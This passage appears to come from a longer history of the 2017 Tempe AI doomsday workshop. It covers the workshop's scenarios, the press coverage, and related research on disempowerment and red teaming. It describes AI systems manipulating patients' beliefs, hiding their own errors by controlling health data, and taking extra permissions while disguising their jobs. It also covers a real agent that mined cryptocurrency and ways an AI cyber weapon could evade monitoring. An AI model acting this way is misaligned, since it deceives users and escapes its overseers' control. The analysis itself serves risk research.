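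Patients' approval would be a poor safeguard. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or take over decisions that depend on their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Problems were more common in personal areas such as relationships and health. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks got more approval than average.

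A second reason for concern is that nobody could detect AI-consult's mistakes. By 2050 it controls health data as well as health care, so it supplies the figures that justify its power. Some people opt out and have much worse health, but they are a poor comparison group because they may differ from everyone else in other ways.

The contributors' most disturbing detail is that there seem to be fewer people with mental and physical disabilities than expected. Better prevention could explain this, but so could changed diagnoses, pressure on prospective parents or the neglect of disabled patients. The contributors did not choose an explanation, and people in their scenario have few ways to investigate.

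One could reply that welfare matters more than control. Sick people already follow advice they don't understand, and few would accept a shorter life to make their own medical decisions. Sharma and colleagues also distinguished disempowerment from deference and from losing a skill. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing they need to live by their own values. By that standard, AI-consult becomes disempowering around 2040, when it starts to manipulate beliefs, rather than when it starts to outperform doctors.

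How far the reply succeeds depends on what welfare includes. If welfare is only health and happiness, most people in 2050 are better off, provided the figures are right. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that on some theories, losing autonomy is itself a loss of welfare. The reply also doesn't address the worry about hidden errors, because someone who cares only about welfare still needs to know whether disabled people are being harmed.

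*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) made a broader argument of the same kind. It argued that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Those who hold back from replacing people lose out to competitors, and companies can use their growing economic power to shape laws and public opinion. The paper called the milder result, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, relative disempowerment, and considered it an enormous loss even if quality of life did not fall.

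AI-consult fits that milder result. Kulveit and colleagues also described absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Nothing in Ranade's scenario would cause this, because AI-consult keeps pursuing good health. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues suggests that this could change, since a government that no longer depended on its citizens' work and taxes would have less reason to keep them healthy.

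The scenario also does not establish that people could never regain control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it, so dependence alone does not qualify. Individuals can still leave AI-consult in 2050, and the contributors did not say why voters could not repeal the data laws.

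Opposition is the least developed part of both accounts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticised Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. Ranade's scenario does include resistance, but the first campaign comes largely from businesses protecting their income, and every later objection fails because the health statistics are good. People have often opposed things that were good for them on average, and a series of unexplained deaths or a scandal over disabled patients could turn the public against AI-consult regardless of the averages.

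## What was reported from the sessions and what followed

The sessions were closed, and little of what the panels said is public. Dina Bass of Bloomberg wrote the only detailed report, dated 2 March 2017, and TechCentral, a South African technology site, republished it in full. Bass described an exchange from the cybersecurity session and part of one from the financial markets session. She mentioned elections and global warfare as subjects but gave none of the arguments about them. Her article omits the runaway scheduler and the medical adviser.

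### Hiding a cyberattack

Fisher presented the cybersecurity scenario under a slide that read "What could possibly go wrong?" Bass compared the imagined weapon to a stealthier, more autonomous version of Stuxnet, the virus that attacked Iran's nuclear programme and then spread beyond it.

The blue team argued that such an attack would be easier to detect because it would need advanced AI, which would require a lot of computing power and communication. The red team thought attackers could easily hide behind innocuous activity. Fisher gave the example of an addictive video game that innocent people would play while the attackers used it as cover. Launchbury judged that the blue team had not done well.

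The team sheet listed Launchbury on the red team for this session, so he was hardly a neutral judge. Fisher, who relayed the red team's reply, had helped write the scenario. They may have been right, but Bass quoted no one from the blue team about the exchange.

The strength of the blue argument depends on where the computing takes place. Developing the weapon might take a great deal of it, but the attackers would do that on their own machines, where the victim can't see it. Once released, the weapon must either run on the victim's computers, which limits how much it can do unnoticed, or exchange messages, which defenders might intercept, with a larger system elsewhere. This constraint is tightest in the briefing's own example of a weapon inside an isolated network, where the video game would be little help.

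The red team had the better case on the open internet. Games keep processors busy and send data constantly, so they could supply computing power as well as disguise traffic, although Bass did not specify which the red team had in mind. Attackers may not need a game. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that they can take over insecure computers and use them to mount more capable attacks, which then seem to come from the computers' owners.

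The cryptocurrency-mining agent at Alibaba offers some support to both sides, since it set off alarms but the researchers did not suspect it at first. Nobody had designed that agent to hide, whereas the makers of a cyber weapon would try to conceal it. Unusual computing activity and network traffic are therefore worth monitoring, but monitoring them would be a weak defence on its own.

### A database of market manipulation

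In the session on markets, blue team members suggested treating manipulators like malware by building a database of known attacks and trying to recognise them. Wellman, who had devised the scenario, said the approach could be useful in finance. Bass did not report a reply from the red team.

The proposal has some merit because manipulators reuse old techniques such as spoofing, and an exchange that had identified a scheme could help others to spot it. But an exchange sees only orders, trades and cancellations, and has no equivalent of the malicious code that an antivirus program can compare with a suspicious file. Honest market makers also cancel many orders, so a false match could stop a legitimate trader.

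The larger difficulty is that manipulators adapt, as the spoofer did in Wellman's later experiment with Wang. Brundage and colleagues argued more generally that if each attack needs its own defence, defenders respond more slowly and are more likely to need outside money. A database would need constant additions and someone to pay for them.

Even so, the same experiment gives the blue team's idea some support, because each disguise also weakened the manipulation. If real manipulators face the same trade-off, a database could limit the damage even from schemes it failed to detect.

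### What the participants took away

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported "numerous actionable take-home messages" from the workshop. Its two examples were further work on the connections between AI safety and cybersecurity, and scope for new regulation in areas such as automated finance and health care.

The first follows from the scenarios. AI safety researchers mostly worry about what a system might do wrong by itself, while security specialists mostly worry about what an intruder might do. But the imagined scheduler, if it gained extra permissions and disguised its jobs, would behave much like an intruder, and some of the controls used against intruders could stop it. The second is vaguer, since the centre proposed no particular rule and did not suggest who should write one. Still, its mention of health care is the only public hint of what came out of the session on AI-consult.

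Launchbury hoped that the policy specialists present would help bring about concrete steps, such as agreements on rules of engagement for cyberwar, automated weapons and robot troops. Nothing public connects any later agreement to the workshop. The organisers had hopes that were easier to meet. Bass reported that they wanted to start conversations, raise awareness and combine ideas from different disciplines.

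### How the story spread

Bloomberg's article was more balanced than its headline, "AI Scientists Gather to Plot Doomsday Scenarios (and Solutions)". Bass wrote that Horvitz and Krauss were seeking a middle ground between AI's boosters and people who feared robot overlords. According to Krauss, some of the project's more pessimistic backers had found Horvitz too positive when planning began about two years earlier. Horvitz argued that AI could earn public confidence only if people aired and addressed every concern. But Bass also called the workshop "a kind of AI doomsday games", and other outlets took up the phrase.

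TechCentral, New Equipment Digest and Financial Advisor all carried Bass's article. TechCentral left the solutions out of its headline. New Equipment Digest kept them in its version, *AI Scientists Gather to Plot Doomsday Scenarios (and Solutions)* (2017), and added an introduction describing "a futuristic game of cops and robbers" whose players hoped to keep the Doomsday Clock from striking midnight. The clock symbolizes how close the world is to catastrophe, and Krauss chaired the board of sponsors of the group that sets it.

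The rewrites introduced errors. Horvitz had told Bass about research on making a self-driving car misread a stop sign as a yield sign, as an example of a weakness that already existed. None of the six scenarios was about self-driving cars, but the University of Michigan notice, published two days after Bass's article, described "hacking self-driving cars" as one of the scenarios that the teams played out. Futurism made the same mistake, as did the Russian state broadcaster RT in *'Who's in control?' Scientists gather to discuss AI doomsday scenarios*.

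RT also merged the workshop with the public debate, giving the whole event the debate's title and placing the "doomsday games" inside it. This made Krauss's reassurance about not wanting to generate fear, which ASU News had published to advertise the debate, appear to be about the closed sessions. Futurism likewise presented avoiding fear as the workshop's purpose, and it took the exchange about the video game as proof of "just how unprepared we are". A single exchange, described by a member of the red team and the chair who had presented the attack, is weak evidence for that conclusion.

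These articles add almost nothing to the evidence about the sessions, because all of them depend on Bass. They also give a poor idea of the organisers' aims. The organisers' letter, circulated by Krauss and Huggins, refers to "adverse outcomes" and gives more space to prevention and early warning than to making things worse. The scheduler and AI-consult did not fit the press's picture of attackers and defenders, so readers would have assumed that every danger began with an enemy.

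Krauss encouraged the association with doomsday to some extent. He told Bass that the workshop had "informed" his thinking about whether the clock should move closer to midnight. He added that some things people consider cataclysmic "may turn out to be just fine".

### The Oxford workshop and the Malicious Use report

The clearest trace of the workshop in later research is one sentence in the February 2018 report by Brundage and 25 colleagues on how people could use AI to harm others. An appendix recommends red teaming for AI and mentions the Origins Project's workshop as another recent effort of this kind, citing only Bass's article. Four of the report's authors (Amodei, Avin, Brundage and Ó hÉigeartaigh) were on the participant list for Tempe, so they would probably have known of any published proceedings.

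The Malicious Use report grew out of a different meeting, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired in Oxford and which ended four days before the Tempe workshop began. The two projects shared subjects and people. Tallinn and the four authors were on both participant lists. Another Tempe participant, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, appears in the report's acknowledgements among the people who had commented on drafts or discussed related topics.

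| | Oxford | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 19–20 February 2017 | 24–26 February 2017 |
| Names on the participant list | 36 | 29 |
| Dangers | Deliberate misuse of AI | Deliberate misuse, accidents and gradual social change |
| Treatment of attack and defence | Participants discussed scenarios, then defences | Opposing panels commented in turn |
| Final step | A smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable | Open discussion of the last scenario |
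| Publication | Report in February 2018 | None known |

The way each meeting ended helps explain why only the Oxford one led to a major publication. On the second day in Oxford, the remaining participants agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and their vote gave its writers a focus. Brundage and Avin then led the drafting and sent the draft to everyone who had attended. The Tempe timetable ended with the sixth session and left no time for choosing among the proposals.

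The workshop scenarios and the report by Brundage and colleagues overlap only partly. Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only people or organisations that meant to undermine someone's security. That ruled out the scheduler and AI-consult scenarios. They also excluded conflicts that escalate out of control because of ever-faster autonomous weapons, a subject close to the Tempe scenario about an accidental war.

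The remaining overlap is mainly automated hacking, forged video and tailored propaganda. Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh had contributed material on these subjects to the Tempe briefing, which went out on the day the Oxford meeting ended. Either group could have taken ideas from the other, or both could have drawn on what the same people already thought. Even the recommendation to use red teaming has a documented origin in Oxford, where participants considered it clearly valuable.

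The appendix also lists several questions about red teaming as open: whether such exercises could find most serious vulnerabilities, how to make sure that people acted on the lessons, and how to extend the method to physical and political dangers. The Tempe panels, in which four of the authors had been due to take part, had already tried the method on elections and war.

### Role-play and the new meaning of red teaming

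Avin later worked on role-play, in which participants act out a possible future. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) reviewed ways of thinking about AI's future, from novels to expert surveys and wargames, and argued that realistic role-play deserved more attention. According to an introductory note to the chapter, Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise about AI, grew directly out of that argument.

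The chapter does not credit Tempe with the idea, so the workshop and the later game can only be said to resemble each other. Its example of a focused study by experts from several fields is the Oxford workshop. On exercises that put people in opposing roles, Avin wrote of knowing "no such exercises on long-term AI futures", which is surprising because Avin had chaired a session in Tempe. Perhaps the Tempe scenarios were not distant enough, since entries were supposed to be set five to 25 years ahead, although the medical one ran well past that limit. Or Avin may not have counted the panels as role-play, because nobody in them acted as a particular government or company and dealt with the consequences of its decisions.

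"Red teaming" has taken on a narrower meaning in AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traced the colours to a wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s, when its red teams looked for weaknesses in classified systems.

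In AI, "red teaming" now mostly means probing a finished model for wrong or harmful responses. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few AI specialists without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

By that definition the Tempe workshop was not red teaming, because the panels had no model to probe. It was closer to an older practice in which people from different fields question a plan's assumptions before anyone builds the system. Majumdar and colleagues want to revive that practice, and suggest asking at the outset whether a problem needs AI and how adversaries might exploit the resulting system.

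Probing a model has the advantage that others can check the findings. A developer can repeat a prompt that produced a dangerous answer and see whether a fix works, whereas nobody could test the red team's video game. But this narrower method would probably miss the dangers in the last two Tempe scenarios, because the scheduler passed its tests and each piece of AI-consult's advice might be sound even as patients came to depend on it.

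Majumdar and colleagues also warned that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks the problems, fixes them and checks the fixes. A company can do this for its own product, but nobody at the Tempe workshop was responsible for the stock market or the internet as a whole, so the workshop depended on participants to take its ideas elsewhere.

Krauss told Bass that the Origins Project planned to publish materials from the closed sessions and might design further workshops around one or two of the scenarios. Neither the materials nor any further workshop seems to have appeared, although a small follow-up meeting could have left no public record.

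### The end of the Origins Project

In July 2018, Arizona State University concluded that Krauss had violated its sexual misconduct policy. It later moved the Origins Project into its Interplanetary Initiative, a programme about humanity's future in space, and dropped the Origins name, according to the student newspaper The State Press in *ASU's Origins Project to move under Interplanetary Initiative*. In October 2018, Krauss sent Epstein a draft memo inviting donors to transfer unspent donations to a non-profit he was setting up. He retired from the university in May 2019. Epstein's foundation, Enhanced Education, had given the Origins Project about $250,000 between 2010 and 2017, according to The State Press' *Former ASU professor Lawrence Krauss received $250,000 from Jeffrey Epstein*, which cited a BuzzFeed News investigation. Epstein had pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting minors for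 prostitution. In his letter of June 2017, Krauss wrote that the foundation had helped to fund the public debate on AI. He had also forwarded the organisers' letter to Epstein, with the scenarios and participant list attached, less than two hours after Huggins sent it. Krauss added only the note "fyi" to the forwarded email, which is preserved in Krauss and Huggins.
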